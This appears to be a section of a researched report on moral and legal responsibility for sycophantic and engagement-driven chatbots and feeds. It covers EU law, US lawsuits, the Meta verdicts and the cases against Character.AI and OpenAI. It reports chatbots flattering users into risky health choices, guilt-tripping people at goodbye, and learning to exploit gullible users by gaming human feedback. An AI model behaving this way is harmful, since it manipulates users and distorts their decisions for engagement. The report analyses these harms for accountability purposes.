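Responsibility depends largely on what a developer should have expected, and that has changed quickly. Before the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, developers already had the 2023 findings of Sharma, Tong and colleagues on raters' bias and the simulations by Williams and colleagues. Since the update, and OpenAI's admission that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, no developer can plausibly be surprised when a reward based on thumbs-ups produces flattery. Meta's caution about predicted thumbs-ups suggests that at least one competitor heeded the warning.

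Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how specifically we describe it. Nobody could have predicted the words "I honor your journey", but everybody knows that training might do something bad, and a standard that vague would make developers responsible for everything. A reasonable middle position is that developers should foresee a failure once someone has published a practical test for it. By that standard, OpenAI should have tested for sycophancy in April 2025, because researchers had already published such tests. The case for blaming a company that missed the targeting of a small group was weaker at the time because the available tests were poor, but it gets stronger as the tests improve.

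The standard should also depend on what a company ought to have known. If only actual knowledge counted, companies that studied their chatbots' effects would create evidence against themselves, and others could avoid the research and plead ignorance. The DSA Observatory (2026), an academic project on EU platform law, treats manipulative patterns as a predictable result of business models built on engagement. If that is right, a company can foresee part of the problem from its business plan before it trains a model.

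### Many people, one reply

Suppose one company trains a language model and a second builds a companion app on it, keeping whichever version brings back the most users. A hobbyist then uses the app to create a jealous character, and when another user says goodbye, the character begs them to stay. The model's developer can blame the app, the app's managers can blame the character, and the hobbyist can say that the character was only fiction. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to assign responsibility when something goes wrong.

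A person's responsibility does not shrink just because others share it. If two managers must both approve a release and either could have refused, each can be fully responsible for it. It is more useful to ask what each person knew and could have changed than to divide responsibility among the people involved.

The people who set the metric, often executives rather than engineers, can change what the company rewards. The people who train the model understand how hard it is optimising that metric and can add penalties or filters, but they may lack the authority to delay a launch. Whoever runs the app sees how users react and can withdraw a version, though a small firm that rents someone else's model may know little about its training. Users know the least about why the chatbot says what it says, although they know their own lives best.

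OpenAI did the first three jobs itself, so no outside supplier shares the blame. If staff did discuss the new version's sycophancy before its release, as the New York Times reported, the people who raised the problem bear less responsibility than the managers who decided to go ahead.

### Whom users blame

In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) looked at how users explain flattery. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written in the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, and sorted the views in them by theme.

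Some users blamed RLHF, describing flattery as a by-product of raters' liking for agreement, which is roughly Matthias's argument. Others blamed the training text, because people write agreeably to each other. Many believed that OpenAI had made the chatbot agreeable on purpose to keep them using it. One cited what they said was an instruction to GPT-4o to match the user's "vibe". If it is genuine, there is no responsibility gap for that part of the behaviour, because a person wrote the instruction. Still others held users responsible, either because a chatbot mirrors what people bring to it or because everyone's reactions help to shape it.

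The by-product and business explanations are compatible, because a company can choose a metric for commercial reasons and get flattery as a side effect. The study can't show how many people hold each view. Its estimates come from word lists, which matched the RLHF explanation in only about 0.05% of the discussion. OpenAI had already published its explanation when these users wrote, so some of them may have been repeating it.

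### Do adults choose what they enjoy?

People who blame users have a serious argument. Adults are free to buy horoscopes and watch television all day, so forbidding them a chatbot that praises them seems condescending. Positive feelings about flattery made up roughly 10% of the forum's discussion and negative feelings roughly 9%, by the same word-list method. Some users said the chatbot's validation had helped them recognise abuse or get through a mental health crisis. Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing all such behaviour could be a mistake.

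This argument works best when people know what they are choosing. Someone who switches on a clearly labelled "encouraging" mode has chosen encouragement, but someone who asks whether they treated their sister unfairly and mistakes the chatbot's approval for a neutral opinion has not. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues mostly could not tell the two apart. The sister didn't choose anything, yet she may never get an apology. The experiments on goodbyes also showed that people who stay in a conversation are not always enjoying it.

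In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, accepts that people enjoy engaging services. But she argues that this is little evidence that they want companies constantly testing how to keep them online for longer than they meant to stay. Her argument supports making engagement features opt-in, so that people actually choose them rather than being presumed to want them, but it doesn't justify banning flattery for adults who ask for it.

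### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers techniques used "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour, so a company can break the rule without intending the distortion.

The system must first use a technique that is subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive. The word "purposefully" seems to reintroduce a requirement of intent. However, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban include systems that learned to manipulate from their training data or by gaming human feedback, even if no person intended it. The simulated chatbots of Williams and colleagues fit that description. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and a company could argue that a technique nobody chose is not purposeful.

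The technique must also materially distort behaviour, which means appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision and so leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Finally, it must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to, to that person or someone else. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Under the Act's preamble, it can build up over time, and the company need not have intended it. The preamble makes allowance for distortion that comes from outside the system and that the company could not reasonably have foreseen, but behaviour learned in training is part of the system.

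The table applies these elements to three replies described earlier. The judgments are arguable because they depend on facts a regulator would have to establish.

| Reply | Technique | Distorted decision | Significant harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One more thing" after a goodbye | Probably manipulative | Staying, for about 80 extra seconds on average | Unlikely from one goodbye, possible after months |
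| Praise for having stopped medication | Manipulative if the user took it for honest advice | Doubtful, since the user had already stopped, unless it kept them from restarting | Likely if they needed the drug |
| Telling a transplant patient to "trust your gut" | Manipulative or deceptive, since it played down the risk | Yes, if the patient would otherwise have taken the dose | Likely |

Training a chatbot on engagement is not illegal in itself. A regulator would need evidence of particular effects, and the company holds most of that evidence. The everyday tactics that most reliably raise engagement are also the hardest to link to a serious injury.

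Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, which makes it useful against a chatbot that targets children. But the list doesn't include loneliness or gullibility, and the simulated chatbots learned to exploit gullibility. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the Act places few other obligations on ordinary chatbots.

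### Addictive feeds and the Digital Services Act

For feeds, the more important law is the Digital Services Act (DSA). It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including foreseeable harm to mental wellbeing. A regulator has to show that a platform failed to look for a risk properly or did too little about it, but not that it meant to harm anyone. The DSA Observatory objects that the law does not directly address design driven by engagement, so its effect on such design depends on how strictly the Commission judges these assessments.

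In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the Digital Services Act. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, lists the features concerned as endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system. AK EUROPA, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, reports that the Commission tentatively judged the platform's countermeasures insufficient. The company may answer a preliminary finding before any ruling. But the finding matters for the moral argument because the Commission is treating a recommender system as a risk that its owner must control, whether or not anyone predicted what the system would show to whom.

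The DSA also bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the ban applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. The DSA defines online platforms as services that store what users post and spread it to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot does not obviously fit that definition.

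### When flattery is a product defect

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products put on the EU market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that a defect in the product caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

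Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, which comes close to a direct answer to Matthias. He thought that a machine's capacity to learn weakened its maker's responsibility, but under the directive a court must consider that capacity, among other things, when deciding whether the product is safe enough. Where several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, so the user doesn't have to work out how the model's developer and the app's owner should divide the compensation.

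A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence would be difficult to use when the defect is flattery, because researchers have been publishing work on sycophancy for several years.

A bigger obstacle is that the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's highest court ruled that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though its wrong advice had injured a reader. It had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. Chatbot companies may argue that a harmful reply is also just bad information. The best answer is that the defect is the software's tendency to praise whatever users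 propose, which no single printed article has. The courts will have to decide whether that distinction holds.

Even then, the claimant has to prove an injury. Hours lost to a manipulative app, or a friendship damaged by bad advice, would not normally count.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, which would cover some of these smaller harms. It would replace the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which, the Commission notes, predates the attention economy. Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on the proposal.

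Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. This change would matter a great deal for companion apps, because a trick that only keeps someone talking could then break consumer law even if they never buy anything. Article 10 would forbid every trader, not just online platforms, from designing or running an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". Because that test concerns likely effects, a company could fail it by accident. It is less clear whether what a chatbot writes is part of its interface.

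The proposal also changes who counts as vulnerable. The current directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the new text adds any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a person's judgment. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal is more critical because exhaustion or loneliness can change how people respond to pressure without being especially grave.

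Article 17 covers addictive features, including autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for daily use and some interactions with AI. According to 张's summary of press accounts of a draft, these would include AI systems that simulate a relationship to keep people talking. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that services would have to let users turn off features that are "designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive use". The words "reasonably foreseen" would make the moral test of foreseeability a legal one. Once a company's own A/B tests or someone else's published study had shown that a feature encouraged compulsive use, the company could no longer defend itself by saying that it had a different purpose.

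In August 2025, Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* noted that "addictive design" had no official legal definition. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) report in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the term has now entered the operative provisions of EU legislative texts for the first time, in this proposal and in the KIDS Act, a proposal on children's safety online.

The think tank ITIF (2026) calls the category made up, objecting that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that a rule against "excessive" use could apply equally to books and television. The objection has some force. The Commission estimates that its proposal would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, but this figure includes the value of lost time, so someone has to decide which hours people would rather have spent differently. But a law against manipulation doesn't need a diagnosis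 of addiction. A regulator could compare how long people stay with how long they had planned to, or ask whether they would turn the feature on if it were off.

The Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it rejected the idea partly out of concern for business models and consumers' experience, although 58% of the consultation respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. An off switch also requires users to turn the features off themselves, and those most attached to a chatbot are probably the least likely to look for it.

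Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover, but the rules would apply only 12 months after the law enters into force. In 2025, Goodwin thought the law could enter into force by late 2027, so the first obligations would apply in late 2028. Domínguez de Olazábal also wants legislators to settle whether a feature can be unlawfully manipulative under Article 10 even if users can turn it off under Article 17. Otherwise, a company might be able to keep farewell messages that make users feel guilty by adding a setting to disable them.

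## How have US courts and states held companies liable?

The United States has no national equivalent of the EU's ban on manipulative AI. Injured people and state governments have instead sued under older laws on negligence, defective products and deceptive business practices. In 2026, such suits over social media led to a $6 million jury award, a $375 million penalty and a settlement worth up to $18 billion. Lawsuits over chatbots began later, and juries have not yet tested most of their claims.

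### The main legal routes

A company is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable company would and someone suffers foreseeable harm as a result. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the judge Learned Hand suggested that a company should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Suppose a test for flattery costs $100,000, and releasing an update without it carries a 1% chance of $50 million in harm that the test would have prevented. The expected harm is $500,000, so skipping the test is negligent. Juries rarely have numbers like these, but the formula shows why a good average rating doesn't settle the matter. It counts serious harm to a few users in full, however pleased everyone else is.

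A design defect claim concerns the product more than the company's conduct. In California, a plaintiff can show either that a product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect or that the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Courts in many other states expect the plaintiff to identify a safer design the company could have used.

A company can also be liable for failing to warn people about a danger it knew or should have known about. But manipulative design may still affect people who recognise it, so a warning could protect a company in court more than it protects users.

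Consumer-protection laws ban unfair or deceptive business practices. A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can usually enforce them without identifying a particular injured customer, and courts can impose a penalty for each violation.

| Route | What the plaintiff must show | Possible claim about a flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Too little care, which caused foreseeable harm | The company released an update without testing for flattery |
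| Defective design | An unreasonably dangerous design, which caused harm | A reward based on approval made harmful praise likely |
| Failure to warn | Silence about a danger, where a warning would have helped | The company didn't tell users that the praise might not be honest |
| Consumer protection | Unfair or misleading treatment of consumers | The company advertised objective advice while knowing that the chatbot flattered people |

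States have also sued for public nuisance, an old claim against conduct that endangers the public, such as polluting a river. If they win, a court can order the company to pay to repair the damage.

### Why plaintiffs attack design instead of content

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally prevents people from holding a platform liable for what its users post. If a video promoting extreme dieting harms a teenager, the family may be able to sue whoever made the video, but usually not the platform that hosted it. Plaintiffs therefore sue over what the company itself built. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. They alleged that it had encouraged their sons, who died in a crash, to drive dangerously fast. Their claim didn't depend on anything another user had posted.

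Courts have since applied similar reasoning to social media features. According to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026), the highest court in Massachusetts ruled in April 2026 that Section 230 does not shield Meta from the state's claims about design.

Reason's *A Jury Hit Meta With a $375 Million Verdict* (2026) objects that state officials have wanted lawsuits like this one for nearly two decades, and that calling the target "product design" lets them avoid the legal protection for speech. The objection has some force, because autoplay keeps people watching only if the videos interest them. It is stronger against claims about ranking, which means choosing what people see, than against claims about notifications sent at 3 a.m.

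Companies also rely on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In a complaint against California's limits on personalised feeds, Meta (2025) argued that its services let billions of people share ideas and discuss politics. The Supreme Court had held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform is expressing itself when it arranges posts according to its own standards, but it left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave. A feed ranked purely by predicted engagement fits that description, although real feeds usually also apply content rules.

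Lower courts have not agreed on whether the First Amendment protects algorithmic feeds. On 5 August 2026, a federal judge in California found that algorithmic feeds served to minors are not protected speech. The next day, a state judge in New Mexico concluded that ordering Meta to change its ranking would probably violate the First Amendment.

The First Amendment and Section 230 defences can conflict. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that a platform's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230, which covers other people's content, did not protect them. A company that describes its ranking as expression may therefore strengthen its First Amendment defence but weaken its Section 230 defence.

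### The Los Angeles verdict

Companies' third main defence is that their products did not cause the injury. A Los Angeles jury considered this defence in the case of a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports her testimony that she developed depression and a distorted view of her body, and ran to the school bathroom to check her likes. Her lawyers blamed infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters.

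They also showed the jury internal documents. According to one memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, even though Instagram's minimum age was 13. Mark Zuckerberg answered that people would not keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. But in the experiments on companion apps, some people stayed in a conversation because the chatbot had made them angry.

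Meta and Google pointed to records of abuse at home and said that Kaley's therapist had never recorded social media as a cause of her problems. But the jury only had to decide whether the apps were a "substantial factor" in her harm. An illness can have several such factors, so the apps didn't have to be the only cause, or even the main one.

On 25 March 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70% of the total ($4.2 million) and YouTube for 30% ($1.8 million). California allows punitive damages only for conduct worse than carelessness, such as consciously disregarding people's safety. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

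In June, the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to order a new trial. *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (Sunil, 2026) reports that she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley "regardless of any of the content found on that platform". Kuhl also noted that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. Meta said it expected an appeal court to overturn the ruling, and Google has argued throughout that YouTube is a streaming service, not social media. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

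The award is tiny for Meta, which took in about $4.2 million from advertising every nine minutes in the second quarter of 2026. The case matters more as a test for the roughly 5,700 similar suits that were pending in California's state and federal courts in June. If every one ended in an award like Kaley's, the total would be about $34 billion. Other juries don't have to follow this one, and many plaintiffs will have weaker evidence, but the possibility of similar awards gives companies a reason to settle.

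Kaley's lawyers challenged features that people had designed and chosen to keep, so the jury did not have to decide whether a ranking system had learned to exploit her.

### New Mexico's penalty and the limits of a court order

New Mexico sued Meta for misleading the public about the safety of its platforms and failing to protect children from sexual predators. On 24 March 2026, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer-protection law. At the maximum of $5,000 each, the penalties came to $375 million. Penalties under this kind of law depend on the number of violations, so the state didn't have to put a dollar value on any child's injury.

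Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, and ruled in August that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million over its effects on young people, including $420 million for treatment. PPC Land reports that he relied on expert Zachary Ward's estimate that 21% of the state's 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. Meta's expert criticised the analysis, but the judge found the expert's own presentation of the data incomplete.

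The same estimate would not be enough to prove an individual child's case. Of 100 children with a mental health concern, about 21 would not have had it without social media, but nobody can tell from the statistics which ones. A child who sued with no other evidence would have about a 21% chance of being one of them, and civil cases normally require a probability above 50%, so individual trials concentrate on family history, medical records and how the person used the app.

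The state also asked the judge to order changes to Meta's recommendation algorithms, but he refused. He found the proposals vague and said they "would directly alter and limit the manner in which platform content is displayed" (quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'*). He accepted that autoplay and infinite scroll could be highly rewarding for adolescents, but left rules on such common features to legislators. So the state won money over Meta's design despite Section 230, but Section 230 and the First Amendment limited what the judge would order Meta to change.

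He did order Meta to hide like counts from under-18s by default, stop most notifications at night and during school, and limit these users to 90 hours a month across the two platforms. Meta's own data showed that the heaviest 1% of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users spent at least 290 minutes a day there, or about 145 hours a month, so the cap would cut their use by more than a third. The judge also told Meta to prevent minors from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots.

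The order applies only in New Mexico. Meta said it would appeal. It also said it remained confident in its record of protecting teenagers online, according to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*.

### What Meta's settlement changes

Later in August, four states took Meta to trial in a federal court in Oakland. Less than ten days later, Meta settled with nearly every state for up to $18 billion, and the judge approved the main agreement the same day, 26 August. Reuters' *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) puts the guaranteed part at about 70%, payable over ten years. Meta will owe most of the rest only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and comparable payments.

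Meta denied wrongdoing. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, the agreement gives private individuals no new right to sue if Meta breaks it, but does not affect existing claims by families and schools. The table shows how the main terms for teenagers relate to what the feed maximises.

| Term | What it changes | Effect on the ranking objective |
|---|---|---|
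| Two-hour daily limit across both apps; no access from midnight to 6 a.m. | How long teenagers can use the apps | None directly, but it limits the engagement that ranking can gain |
| Notifications muted in school hours; like counts hidden | What draws teenagers back | None |
| Option of a non-personalised feed | How the feed orders posts for those who choose it | Removes personalised ranking for those users |
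| Independent auditor | What the states can find out | None directly |

The feed option is the only one of these terms that replaces engagement ranking. It applies only if a teenager chooses it or a parent requires it, though Meta says it will periodically remind teenagers about it. Meta can keep ranking by engagement for everyone else. In the 2020 election experiments, a chronological feed cut the time people spent on Facebook by about a fifth, so Meta has little commercial reason to encourage the switch.

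The time limit removes part of the incentive to change users. A feed can't gain more time from a teenager who already reaches two hours a day, unless a parent raises the limit, but it can still gain up to 90 minutes from one who normally stops after half an hour. It can also still be optimised for clicks and comments within the two hours.

The auditor could make a larger difference in the long run. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that this person or firm will have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. The auditor could in principle check which signals enter the ranking score and whether the versions that won A/B tests changed teenagers' habits. But the auditor's job is to check whether Meta is keeping the agreement, which doesn't forbid ranking by engagement. Meta must correct any serious weakness the auditor finds,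 but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding, and the public will see only summaries.

Bansal and Hendrix also quote critics who object that the agreement does not change infinite scroll or the default algorithms and relies too much on parents. These criticisms are fair, since the settlement is about compulsive use. Still, the agreement goes further on ranking than New Mexico's order does, probably because a company can agree to changes that a court might not have the power to impose.

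### Lawsuits over chatbots

Section 230 protects companies from liability for other people's content, so it fits these cases poorly, because a chatbot composes its own replies. It is harder to argue against Section 230 protection when a user has designed the character, as on many companion apps. Companies can still argue that the replies are protected speech and that a chatbot is not a product.

Both arguments came up in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to seem human and draw children into intense relationships with them. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not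 for claims about ideas expressed in it. She also said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

The companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, on undisclosed terms. Conway's ruling had only allowed the claims to proceed, on the assumption that the allegations were true. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the allegations were true.

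*Raine v. OpenAI* comes closer to alleging harm from a learned behaviour. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August for negligence, defective design and failure to warn. They alleged OpenAI had deliberately given GPT-4o features that foster dependence, including memory for personal details, flattery that affirmed Adam's feelings and human-like expressions of empathy. An amended complaint alleged that the company had weakened its suicide safeguards to increase engagement.

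OpenAI denied responsibility. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing safeguards, and that he had been at risk for years before using ChatGPT.

Flattery can emerge from training without anyone having asked for it, unlike ChatGPT's memory, which people chose to add. OpenAI's post-mortem on its flattering update may help the Raines show that ratings can produce such behaviour. But the company released that update about two weeks after Adam died, so it can't have contributed to his death. His parents would have to show that an earlier version was also dangerously flattering and that OpenAI should have known. The reports that the previous version had problems too would be relevant, though they don't show how it behaved with Adam.

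State governments have mostly sued under consumer-protection law. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, summarises several of these cases. Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies, filed in January 2026, alleges that the company hooks minors with deceptive and addictive "design loops". Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, filed in June, alleges that their marketing led people to believe ChatGPT had clinical expertise. Kentucky therefore needs to show how the product keeps children talking, while Florida needs to compare advertisements with the chatbot's accuracy. In late 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, which may limit future harm but doesn't resolve claims about past harm.

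At least eight states, including Arizona, Idaho and Kansas, sued OpenAI in October 2026. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI* (2026) reports allegations that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and acts agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends. The states say that OpenAI could have foreseen these harms and that it misled people about how well it tested the chatbot. In AsiaOne's account, the states blame the pursuit of profit in general and don't identify a reward that taught ChatGPT to behave this way.

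OpenAI answered that it has built protections for children and continues to improve them, and that it wants rules for the whole industry, not just one company. In August it had introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards, possibly after all the incidents in the lawsuits. The company also said teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, but that average could hide a dependent minority. If 3 teenagers in 100 used it for three hours a day and the others for nine minutes, the average would still be about 14 minutes.

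### State laws on chatbots

In the first seven months of 2026, 34 states considered about 100 bills specifically on chatbots, and governors signed 16. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) found that most proposals would require chatbots to disclose regularly that they are not human, refer users who show signs of suicidal thinking to help, and not pose as licensed professionals. The state's attorney general usually enforces these requirements.

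Many states have used a 2025 California law, SB 243, as a model. It requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. An early draft would also have restricted unpredictable rewards, like a slot machine's occasional payouts, but legislators removed this restriction before passing the bill.

Some later proposals go further and limit unpredictable rewards and manipulative design for minors. These provisions come closest to regulating engagement techniques, because a company could break them even if its chatbot never discussed suicide or sex. By contrast, a reminder every three hours would not have appeared in the 15-minute conversations in which De Freitas and colleagues tested manipulative goodbyes.

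JCOTS points out that the laws' long lists of exemptions may excuse mainstream chatbots, that terms such as "reasonable efforts" are vague, and that attorneys general often lack the staff to enforce the laws. Companies may also challenge restrictions on chatbots under the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive speech as well as the right to speak.

The commission recommends that Virginia require easy exits from conversations, usage summaries after each session and a default model with limited sycophancy. A ban on making it harder to leave than to stay could directly cover chatbots that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye. The sycophancy limit would need an agreed test, since companies and regulators could otherwise disagree about whether a chatbot was flattering a user or being kind.

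Congress had passed no chatbot law by August. The Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, which had passed the House of Representatives, would require break reminders for minors after three hours with a chatbot and let them opt out of platforms' personalised recommendations. Another proposal, the SAFE BOTs Act, would block states from making their own laws on the matters it covers.

### Proving harm from a learned behaviour

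A plaintiff can trace autoplay to the people who approved it, but may find that nobody wrote flattery into the chatbot. One reckless reply is weak evidence, because the company can call it a fluke and because a claim about particular words looks like a claim about speech. Evidence of how often the same version approved of dangerous plans across many test conversations would be more useful. Lawyers would need access to that version to run the tests, and the company may have withdrawn it years before the trial.

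Linking the behaviour to a particular reward is harder still. The clearest evidence would be a comparison between models trained with and without users' ratings, which is missing from OpenAI's post-mortem. Courts can order companies to hand over relevant records before a trial, so a plaintiff might obtain existing test models and internal results. A court is less likely to make a company train a new model for the comparison.

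The plaintiff then has to show that the flattery influenced this user's decisions and that those decisions led to the injury. Suppose a jury thinks it 80% likely that the reward caused the flattery, 80% likely that the flattery influenced the user and 80% likely that this led to the injury. If the three are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.8³, or about 51%. Juries normally consider each element separately instead of multiplying, but the calculation shows how much doubt can build up over three likely steps. General research can't yet help plaintiffs much with this proof, since JCOTS found little evidence that particular chatbot features cause emotional harm across the population.

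Evidence that a company knew about a behaviour can be enough to show that harm was foreseeable, and plaintiffs don't usually have to prove that the company wanted the behaviour. In the New Mexico case, an internal Meta test from 2019 found that 26% of the people its system recommended to groomers were teenagers. Presumably nobody intended those recommendations, but once staff had the result, Meta could no longer say it was unaware of the problem.

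A plaintiff who sues over a system's release instead of its training can sometimes avoid having to show which reward caused the behaviour. If a company should have tested for flattery and didn't, its negligence doesn't depend on where the flattery came from. The plaintiff would still have to show that a test would have revealed the danger and that the company could have reduced it, for instance by giving the system safer instructions or collecting ratings after the outcome was known.

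A state that sues for deception may not need to prove an injury either, if it can show that the company advertised safety tests it had not properly carried out. The violation would then be the false advertising, so the company could comply by making fewer promises about safety while continuing to train its chatbot on users' approval.
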